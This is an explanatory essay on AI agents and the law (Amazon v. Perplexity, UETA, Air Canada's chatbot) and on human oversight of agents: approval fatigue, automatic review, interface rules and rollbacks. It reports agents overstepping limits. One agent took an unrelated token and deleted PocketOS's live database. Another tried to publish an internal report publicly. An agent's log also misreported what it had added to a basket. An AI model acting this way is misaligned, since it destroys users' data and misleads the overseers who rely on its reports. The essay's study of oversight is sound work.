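2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the page.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the browser, which sends any new request to Amazon.

The court found the clearest account of this process in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with Mozilla and three other organisations to support Perplexity. According to the brief, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

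Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. After technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter failed, Amazon sued in November 2025. It complained of a worse shopping experience, but SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that the real issue might be advertising, because targeted advertisements don't work unless people see them.

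On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's systems and to destroy the Amazon data they had collected. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision about a company that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. Power's users had let it into their Facebook accounts, but the court held that their permission was no longer enough once Facebook had told Power to stop. Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had similarly ignored Amazon's refusal.

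Her order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, paused it in March. The court overturned it on 4 August.

### Why the court held that the customer was the one acting

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds their authorisation, and obtains information. A company that sues must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The judges only had to decide who had accessed Amazon's computers.

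The judges began with the meaning of "access", which the Supreme Court had earlier defined as entering a computer system or a part of one. Perplexity's servers had not entered Amazon's, because only the customer's browser communicated with Amazon's servers. The judges then considered whether Perplexity had entered through the Assistant. They read "whoever" to mean a person and called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". In their view, the customer had used this tool to enter Amazon's site, and Perplexity had not entered merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

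A tool can have more than one user, so calling the Assistant a tool doesn't settle the matter. The customer tells it what to buy, and Perplexity's servers determine where it clicks. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung described the situation in a way that favoured Amazon. Stockopedia quotes him as saying that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy. In the end, the decision was based on the route that the requests took.

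The court also distinguished *Power Ventures* on the basis of that route. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, Power's own systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. The judges in that case also focused on authorisation and largely assumed that Power had accessed Facebook's servers. The Ninth Circuit found a closer match in a 2022 case about BrandTotal, whose browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user. The Assistant does much more than that extension did, but neither maker's servers contacted the site.

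The court was also cautious because the CFAA is a criminal statute as well as a basis for lawsuits, and courts resolve ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were guilty of hacking, its customers might be guilty of helping it. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed too, because although that law defines access more broadly, it still applies to the person who causes the access.

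### The limits of the ruling

The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They did not decide whether Amazon's refusal made the visits unauthorised, whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, or whether a company with more control over its agent would count as accessing a site. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the appeal concerned only a preliminary injunction, so the court was judging Amazon's chances of winning on an early record, and the case continues.

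On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, according to FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with how its own servers work. The August ruling rests on a description of how those servers work, so Perplexity could lose much of its protection if that description is wrong.

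### An agent on the company's own servers

Many agents don't run on the customer's computer. OpenAI's Operator, for example, used a browser hosted by OpenAI, so the shop received its requests from OpenAI's machines. Such an agent is much closer to Power's service. A court would probably more easily find that the company running the agent had accessed the shop, and would then have to decide whether the customer's permission outweighs the shop's refusal.

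The company could still argue that the customer is the one acting. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, mentions a copyright case about Cablevision, which recorded television programmes for customers on its own equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. Goldman also mentions a 2007 case that points the other way, in which Ticketmaster won against RMG. RMG supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets and, as Goldman understands the facts, relayed their requests through its own network addresses.

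If courts treat hosted agents differently, the legal result could depend on where the browser runs, even when a customer gives the same model the same instruction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) already advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit. Following this advice may reduce developers' legal risk without changing what the agents do on those sites.

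### An agent that works for days without instructions

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) requires intentional access. Suppose a customer tells an agent to keep her household supplied and doesn't check on it for two weeks. During that time, it opens an account at a shop she has never heard of and enters a part of the site that is closed to customers. She didn't intend this access, and the agent can't form an intention that the statute recognises.

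The Ninth Circuit noted that the Assistant needed both the user's direction and Perplexity's instructions to work. An agent on a two-week errand has a weaker connection to its user, but its developer doesn't necessarily gain control over it and may know nothing about the household or the shop. A court could hold that the customer's general instruction covers whatever the agent does to carry it out, which seems harsh if she could not have foreseen the intrusion. Or it could find that nobody had the necessary intent. The shop would then have to show that someone was careless, for instance because the developer released an agent it knew tended to get around access controls.

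### An agent that a site has banned

Amazon had banned Perplexity's Assistant before it sued, but the ban did not affect the hacking claim because the court did not address whether the access was authorised. The court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms bind Amazon's customers, so the ruling partly shifts the dispute from Perplexity to the people who use its browser.

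Amazon, for example, blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, after asking Meta to remove the store from it, as Bishop (2026) reported on 20 September in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Constantin quotes Amazon's message to users that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords without seeing them.

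A site can win under contract law even where the CFAA doesn't help it. Ropes & Gray describes how hiQ, a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles, won an important CFAA ruling in 2022 but later lost because it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Amazon may have a harder contract case against Perplexity, because it would have to show that Perplexity itself had agreed to the terms or had wrongly encouraged customers to break them.

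Goldman sees problems whether courts enforce every ban or none. If they enforce every ban, someone could face serious legal claims for failing to read the terms of each site an agent visits, but if they enforce none, site owners lose a right they need against hostile traffic. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the ruling partly because journalists and researchers also automate their access to platforms, and a company that can exclude a rival's agent by contract can also exclude their tools.

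### Contracts made without a person

Contract law dealt with automated buyers much earlier. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that can start an action or respond to one without a person's review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what they did or read the terms. A person can also form a contract with a program, for instance by ordering shoes from a shop's website. The drafters' comments describe the program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results, which is close to the Ninth Circuit's reasoning 27 years later.

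Section 10 protects people who make mistakes. If a customer types 10 pairs of shoes instead of one, and the shop's system gives her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she can cancel the order. She must tell the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the shoes, and not have used them. Most shops avoid such cancellations by showing a confirmation page.

The drafters wrote this rule to protect a person dealing with a machine, so it fits poorly when the customer has an agent of her own. Section 10 covers an error "made by the individual", but her agent ordered the ten pairs. The agent also passed the confirmation page, where it could have corrected the number. She would probably have to rely on the general law of mistake, which usually releases a buyer only if the seller had reason to know of the error or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair.

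The Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), from the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, is a text that countries can adopt as their own law. It recognises contracts that automated systems form without human review. It attributes a system's actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out, unless the parties have agreed on another method.

The Model Law also prevents the other party from relying on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. A shop that receives an order for 10,000 pairs from a household account should probably suspect a fault. It would have no reason to suspect one in an order for a single pair in the wrong colour, so the customer would be bound. The rule covers only the two parties to the contract and doesn't decide whether the customer can recover her money from the agent's developer.

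A Singapore case shows why it is hard to assess what a party knew when programs trade with each other. In 2017, a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine caused other traders' accounts to buy from a trading program, run by the firm B2C2, at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), the majority of the Court of Appeal considered what the programmer had known and intended, found no sign that he had tried to exploit such errors, and ruled for B2C2. The programmer had written the program's fallback price into the code himself. When a language model sets its own prices during a negotiation, no programmer has made a comparable decision for a court to examine.

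### What a company's chatbot promises

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerns an automated system's statements. Jake Moffatt had to fly to a grandmother's funeral, and Air Canada's chatbot said passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. According to another page on the airline's site, passengers couldn't claim the fare after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund, pointing out that the chatbot's answer had linked to the correct page.

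The airline also argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The British Columbia tribunal that heard the claim took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that a customer had no reason to trust one part less than another. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

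The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault when a company puts the system on its own site. The reasoning is less useful when the customer uses their own system. If Air Canada's page had been correct and the passenger's own agent had misread it, the airline would have made no false statement. The passenger would have needed a claim against the agent's developer, whose terms of use would probably warn that the agent makes mistakes.

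### Rules that rely on human effort

Some rules work only because people rarely use them. A US agency that proposes a regulation must usually let the public comment and must respond to the significant points. Anyone in the EU can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds on them, normally for free, and the company has a month to answer. Lawmakers could leave out limits on the number of comments, or on how many companies one person may ask, because writing takes time.

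The time it takes to write is a latent constraint in Surden's sense, so removing it creates a legal problem as well as an administrative one. When a technology removes such a constraint, lawmakers who do nothing have in effect changed the rule. In his view, they should notice the change and decide whether to replace the lost constraint with a legal one.

An agency's workload is roughly

staff time = number of comments × time to review each one.

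An agency employee who spends ten minutes reading each public comment needs about 333 hours for 2,000 comments. If AI agents raise the number to 200,000, reading them would take about 33,000 hours, or some 17 years of one employee's work. Agencies have long handled mass campaigns by grouping identical letters and reading one from each group. A language model can make this harder by wording every letter differently, but an agency can use its own model to find letters that make the same argument.

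Automated public comments predate today's AI agents. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake, including 7.7 million that a single college student had submitted with simple software. In 2019, the Harvard student Max Weiss used an early language model to send 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, more than half of all those received. People he asked to identify the generated comments did no better than chance.

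Some more recent applications and campaigns are harder to call fake. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that Southern California's air quality agency had received more than 20,000 comments against proposed limits on gas heaters, many of them through a platform that uses AI to help write them. Some of the people staff contacted said they hadn't sent the comments in their names, but other senders may well have held the opinions they signed. The agency's board rejected the limits in 2025, but the proposal had other opponents, so the vote doesn't show that the comments changed anyone's mind.

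In September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began limiting each researcher to six applications a year. It had received more than 40 from one researcher in a single round and suspected that some scientists were using AI to produce applications. Most researchers had previously submitted fewer than six a year because proposals took so long to write.

The effort of appealing also deters people with good claims. The health research organisation KFF found that customers of the insurers on HealthCare.gov appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, but insurers reversed 44% of the denials that were appealed. The people who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who didn't, so the others would probably succeed less often. An agent that files appeals would still help many patients who are too ill or busy to write their own. Insurers that complained about the number of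 appeals would be defending money they save partly because customers are too exhausted to appeal.

### Adding inefficiency on purpose

Paul Ohm and Jonathan Frankle, in *Desirable Inefficiency* (2018), studied engineers who deliberately make systems slower or more wasteful to protect something else they value. The stock exchange IEX sends orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds and takes away the advantage of traders with slightly faster connections. Bitcoin makes computers solve useless puzzles before they can add to its record of payments, so that rewriting the record takes a lot of computation.

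Their examples suggest that a designer should first identify which burden provided the protection. Writing a public comment used to take a person's attention, which an agent doesn't run short of. If a comment site makes each visitor wait ten minutes, a person may give up while the agent waits. A fee or a puzzle like Bitcoin's would cost an agent's owner money, but a well-funded campaign could afford either more easily than a retired teacher could.

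A cap like NIH's targets volume more directly, but it requires the agency to know who is applying. That is easy for research grants, which go to named scientists at known institutions. For public comments, a cap would require some of the identity checks that endanger whistleblowers and exclude people without documents. EU data protection law instead lets a company refuse or charge for requests that are clearly unfounded or excessive. This works when one person keeps writing to the same company, but not when a million people's agents each send one reasonable request.

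### Whether existing law is enough

Those who think existing law is enough can point to how often courts have already found a responsible person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US case law, says that a computer program can't legally be an agent and is an instrument of the person who uses it. Air Canada lost on similar reasoning, and so did Amazon on its hacking claim. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that the law doesn't need to establish a machine's intentions, because it can judge the people and companies behind the machine against objective standards, such as reasonable care. The law already does this in many negligence and product liability cases.

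Judges can also wait to see how agents work before ruling on them. A statute written in 2024 might have assumed that shopping agents could barely use a website. The Ninth Circuit decided only the questions that Comet's design raised, so a later court can treat a hosted or more independent agent differently.

The drawbacks are cost and inconsistency. Goldman expects courts to examine closely what each developer does for its users, and to treat the developer as the legal actor past some undefined point. Large companies can afford to litigate where that point lies, but a small developer may give up after one letter from Amazon. EFF, which often discusses the CFAA with worried developers, makes a similar complaint about that law.

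Some legislators have made narrow changes. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case, including who was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as the price of a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city.

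A bolder proposal would place legal duties on the agents themselves. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law could require AI agents to obey certain rules without giving them any rights, and that developers should design them to refuse illegal orders. Such a duty would cover an agent that breaks into a closed part of a site when no person intended it to. But courts cannot fine an agent, so they would have to enforce the duty against developers or users, which again raises the question of which of them is responsible.

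Existing rules mostly produce sensible results for purchases and promises, and a short amendment could extend section 10 of UETA to a customer's agent. Tort and contract law don't help with rules that rely on human effort to limit volume, because sending one more lawful comment violates neither. Courts can't supply a limit that the legislature never wrote, so agencies that need one will have to set it themselves, as NIH did, or ask for the power to do so.

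## What people can see, stop and undo

Courts mostly treat an agent as a tool of its user, which assumes that the user can control it. Oversight is a person's ability to notice that something has gone wrong, understand what happened, stop the agent and reverse the damage. An interface can make one of these easier and another harder.

Suppose a shop uses an agent to refund customers whose parcels arrived late, and an employee supervises it. The agent can open each order on a visible screen and click "Refund", or it can send order numbers and amounts to the shop's payment system through an API.

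If the employee is watching the screen, she can see the agent type a refund of €900 instead of €90. She can't see an API call as it happens, but the call can leave an exact entry in a log, and simple software can alert her to any refund above €200. Without an alert, the entry helps only if someone reads the log.

Understanding depends on legibility, which is how well a person can tell from the available record what an agent did and why. The employee may watch the agent refund an order without realising that it has mistaken the order date for the delivery date. The screen shows her the page the agent was using, while a log of API calls may contain only the order number and the amount. The agent can add its own account, but this may be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user had an agent order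 food. The agent's text log listed three items as added to the basket, and the user believed it, but the basket in the browser held only two. A record is even harder to follow when it is split among several agents.

To stop the agent, the employee has to react in time. If she needs 30 seconds to notice a mistake and press pause, an agent making six refunds a minute on the screen will have made three more, and one making 600 a minute through the API will have made 300. But the payment system can cancel the agent's API key, which blocks further refunds even if the agent ignores the pause button. If the agent is working on the screen, she can take over the mouse and finish the order herself.

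Stopping an agent can also leave work half done. If the agent has paid a refund but not yet marked the order as refunded, someone may pay it again. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* that designers must decide whether an interrupted agent should halt at once or finish its current step.

Whether anyone can reverse an action depends more on the action than on the interface. If an agent issues 300 wrong refunds, a log of its API calls makes them easier to find, although the shop still has to get the money back. But commands can skip a program's protections, so deleting a file with a command may erase it immediately instead of moving it to the recycle bin.

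### How many actions a person can check

If the agent works at least as fast as the reviewer, then

share checked = actions the reviewer checks per minute ÷ actions the agent takes per minute.

If the employee can check four refunds a minute, she can cover 67% of the six made each minute by the agent using the screen, but only 0.67% of the 600 made by the agent using the API. Checking all 600 would take 150 employees.

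She could review refunds in batches instead. If she can scan a table of 100 refunds in a minute, she covers 17% of the faster agent's work, spending 0.6 seconds on each refund. She would probably spot a €900 refund among small ones, but not a wrong delivery date. Either the agent would have to wait for her approval, or she would see the mistakes only after it had paid the money.

Random sampling works well for common errors. If a share p of refunds are wrong and she checks n of them carefully, the chance that she finds at least one error is

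1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1% of refunds are wrong and she checks 240 in an hour, she has a 91% chance of seeing at least one wrong refund and learning that the agent has a problem. By the end of that hour, the agent will have made about 360 wrong refunds. Sampling is much worse at preventing a single disastrous refund, which has a 0.67% chance of being in her sample.

Automatic review uses software to pick out the actions that need attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which a model reviews a coding agent's actions before they run. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, and the model then reasons about the flagged actions. The filter alone stopped 8.5% of harmless actions. The full system stopped 0.4% of them, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

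A refund system might have quite different error rates. At these rates, if one refund in a thousand is harmful, the full system would flag about 2.9 of the 600 refunds each minute, few enough for the employee to check them all. About five in six would be false alarms. The filter alone would produce 51 false alarms a minute, far more than she could check. Even with the full system, about six harmful refunds an hour would go through without anyone looking at them.

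### Checks that miss the error

These calculations count the actions a person checks. A check may still miss the error, so

share of errors found = share of actions checked × chance that a check finds the error.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied that second factor with 36 people who used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent fault that passed the automatic checks in two, and had a visible fault that failed the checks and was explained in a comment in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

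Participants readily identified the visible faults but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones. The share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second, after they saw how their earlier solutions had done. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent fault remained, the participant rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few of these failures came from not checking at all. In one task, the code had to total a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example supplied with the task again would not necessarily reveal this. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent fault:

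| Stage reached | Cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults in other ways. In five cases, they misread the evidence in front of them, so making an error visible doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand it.

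The researchers also recorded participants' gaze, heart activity and breathing to look for signs of careful oversight. None of these measures reliably distinguished people who fixed a fault from those who missed it. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks where they fixed it. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair. Still, an employer who counted clicks and keystrokes could mistake careful reviewers for idle ones.

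A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people. The results also depend on which faults the study used, since the share of people who fixed them ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks.

### Showing people more of the agent's work

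Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent that displays its browser live and keeps screenshots and a written record of its steps. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those users noticed.

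The participants found the full record long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three kinds of summary. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, which may explain part of the gap. The flowchart may also have done worse because it shows little except the process, and people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the process had looked reasonable.

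For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements to the full record and compared this design with the original. People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new design and 271 with the original. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new design and 73% with the original, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. But when people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new design, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

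The new design put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had recorded as met, even when the record was wrong. This may explain some of the added confidence. Presenting the record more clearly helps people navigate it, but to catch errors in it they need evidence from another source, such as the aquarium's own price list.

### How developers supervise agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. All had experience with agents, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent work. They did more before it started, such as listing files it must never delete, agreeing on a plan and dividing the job into small pieces, and they reviewed the result afterwards.

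This makes sense when the pieces are small, because the agent soon finishes each one. But the developers also took shortcuts in their reviews. Several read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others relied on passing tests, which would not have exposed the silent faults in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. Some trusted the agent most on work they knew least about, such as code that used an unfamiliar programming library.

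The developers were more careful when mistakes would have serious consequences. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations. When an agent went off course, correcting it midway often failed. One developer usually had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again, so a pause button was useful mainly for ending the run.

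### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the habit of approving frequent permission requests without reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier post. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Plans may also need changing more often than individual commands do. Anthropic got better evidence from a coding study with 1,053 paid testers recruited by an outside firm. Each tester saw one request whose text had been replaced by a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, while automatic review blocked 89% of the same commands.

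Human review would have added little to automatic review in this test. The testers refused only six commands that automatic review allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. But the testers were not working on their own projects, and they might have read more carefully if their own files had been at risk. Anthropic also published these results to explain why it was making automatic review the default. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

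By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users let the agent act without individual approval in about 20% of sessions and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

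Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to intervening when something goes wrong. That can be a sensible use of attention if the user notices the problem and can still undo it. For example, a user can restore a badly edited file from a saved earlier version, but can't restore a deleted database that has no backup.

### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

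*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more steps than a person can follow, so the person begins to approve them out of habit. Because the agent does the work, the person also gets less practice and gradually loses the skill to recognise a bad result. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which a better machine leaves its operator less prepared for the rare case it can't handle. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may train later models on users' approvals, which could teach the models to write plans that tired people accept.

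There is some evidence that people's attention declines during a session. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been less careful from the start.

The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns older automation or chatbots. One study, for example, found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that doesn't show whether they would miss an agent's mistakes. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe a developer who struggled to make a small change to code that an agent had written. The developer was unfamiliar with that code, which is different from having forgotten how to program.

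Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%. If using agents does erode programming skill, oversight should get worse. But people with more experience of agents were no worse at fixing faults than people with less. The study tested 36 participants only once, so it could easily have missed a slow decline. A better test would follow people for months and have some of them work without agents. The proposed effect on training is also untested, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a "potential" feedback loop.

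One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as they happen. This difference explains why supervising an agent is harder, but not why people couldn't get better at it. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues improved after they learned which faults they had missed, although practice and the choice of tasks may also have contributed.

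Some remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose would provide similar feedback. An employer could plant known errors, called canaries, in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. This measures the chance that a check finds an error, which an approval rate doesn't measure. Reviewers could also take turns, regularly do the task without AI, or record their own judgement before seeing the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance.

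### Regulating the agent's own interface

Feng and colleagues propose that governments regulate the interfaces through which people control agents. They examined 22 agent systems and identified six designs that a law could require.

| Design | What it offers the user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning, plans and actions | A record of each step, live or afterwards | The stated reasons may be false, and too much detail can overwhelm people |
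| Interruption and takeover | A way to pause the agent or do a step personally | Actions already under way may need further handling |
| Watch mode | Closer supervision and less data collection on sensitive sites | A person can be present without paying attention |
| User-written rules | Limits on actions and conditions for asking permission | The agent may misread vague rules |
| Editable memory | A way to correct or delete what the agent has stored | Developers may hide it deep in a settings menu |
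| Sandbox status | A display of whether the agent is still confined to a sealed-off part of the computer | Poor measurements may give false reassurance |

Laws already require marketing emails to include a working unsubscribe button, so companies have to build the function behind it. A rule requiring a pause button would likewise force developers to build agents that can pause. Feng and colleagues would start with the features that companies have least reason to offer. Many agents already display their reasoning, for example, but few show whether their sandbox is secure.

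The proposal describes what interfaces contain but doesn't test whether they help people oversee agents better. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results suggest that a legal duty to display reasoning could make users more confident without making them more accurate. A duty to provide a pause button looks safer, because an inspector can press it and see whether the agent stops. Feng and colleagues themselves want researchers to test rules on users, and they want evaluators to check that the required features work.

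None of the six designs is mainly a way to undo completed actions. Rules about interfaces would also have little effect on an agent that works overnight through an API, unless they required the agent to wait for a person or send an alert.

### Oversight layers and rollbacks

Chan and colleagues propose an *oversight layer*, which combines a system for detecting when an agent needs intervention with an interface for intervening. The shop's oversight layer might hold any refund above €200 until the employee approves it. The reviewer can also be another program. When Anthropic's automatic review blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user decides.

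An oversight layer can record who approved what, which Chan and colleagues think would help assign responsibility. Approval fatigue weakens this benefit, because a tired employee may approve a request just to dismiss it. Companies may also offer less control than users need, particularly if they earn money from an agent's purchases.

*Rollbacks* undo what an agent has done. They need a mechanism, such as a saved copy of a database, and a way for someone to request a rollback. Banks already void fraudulent payments, and social media companies take down posts. A shop could start using oversight layers and rollbacks on its own, whereas agent IDs work only if other companies recognise them.

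Some actions can't be undone. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that injures someone while operating a robot. They also list leaks of sensitive information among the problems that rollbacks could address, but rollbacks can't undo every leak. The shop can cancel a leaked password, but if the agent publishes customers' addresses, the shop can't recover copies that strangers have already made. Anthropic describes a similar near miss, in which its agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the software blocked it. Nobody can reliably recall a message that someone has read, or restore deleted data that has no backup. A person or program has to stop such actions beforehand, so the employee's four checks a minute are most valuable there.

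Rollbacks also create problems for other people. Shops may resist them because they can't predict demand if agents' orders are often reversed. If someone else pays to repair the damage, developers might put less work into oversight layers, and users might watch their agents less closely. Chan and colleagues suggest treating rollbacks like insurance, with a premium or a deductible, so that users bear part of the cost of a mistake.

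## Whether infrastructure built for agents helps or hurts human control

Agent-native infrastructure means the interfaces, protocols, identity systems and payment systems designed for agents, including oversight layers and rollbacks. People who want humans to stay in control disagree about whether to build more of it. Some fear that it will remove delays and obstacles that now keep agents' mistakes small. Others expect it to let people restrict agents more precisely than a web page can. Both sides can cite what happened to PocketOS, a small software company, in April 2026.

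### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its data with Railway, a hosting company. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes how a coding agent deleted that data on 24 April.

The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. Its credentials didn't match, and it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It looked for an API token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses, but it gave full access to the account. The agent used it to send a single command to delete a volume that held the live database.

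The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups. The newest backup Crane could still use was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, who announced the recovery that Sunday.

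Crane complained that nothing stood between the command and the loss of the data. People using Railway's dashboard had more protection. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, while the API deleted volumes at once. In the forum post *Postgres volume lost*, the customer antjanlaban (2026) describes deleting the wrong volume through the same API command on 13 April, and doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee confirmed in reply that the dashboard queues a deletion and emails the user a restoration link, but that the API "bypasses this safeguard". The employee called the deletion permanent, although Railway recovered PocketOS's data after the same command.

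The evidence for a confirmation step is a little weaker. Abdelwahab writes that people have to confirm the deletion of a project and that volume deletions "work the same way", which might refer only to the delay. The published code of Railway's command-line program includes a confirmation dialog for deleting a volume, which the user can choose to skip. The program also asks logged-in users for a security code if they have turned on two-factor authentication, but it skips this check for API tokens. If the published code matches what customers had in April, people faced both a confirmation and a delay that the API lacked.

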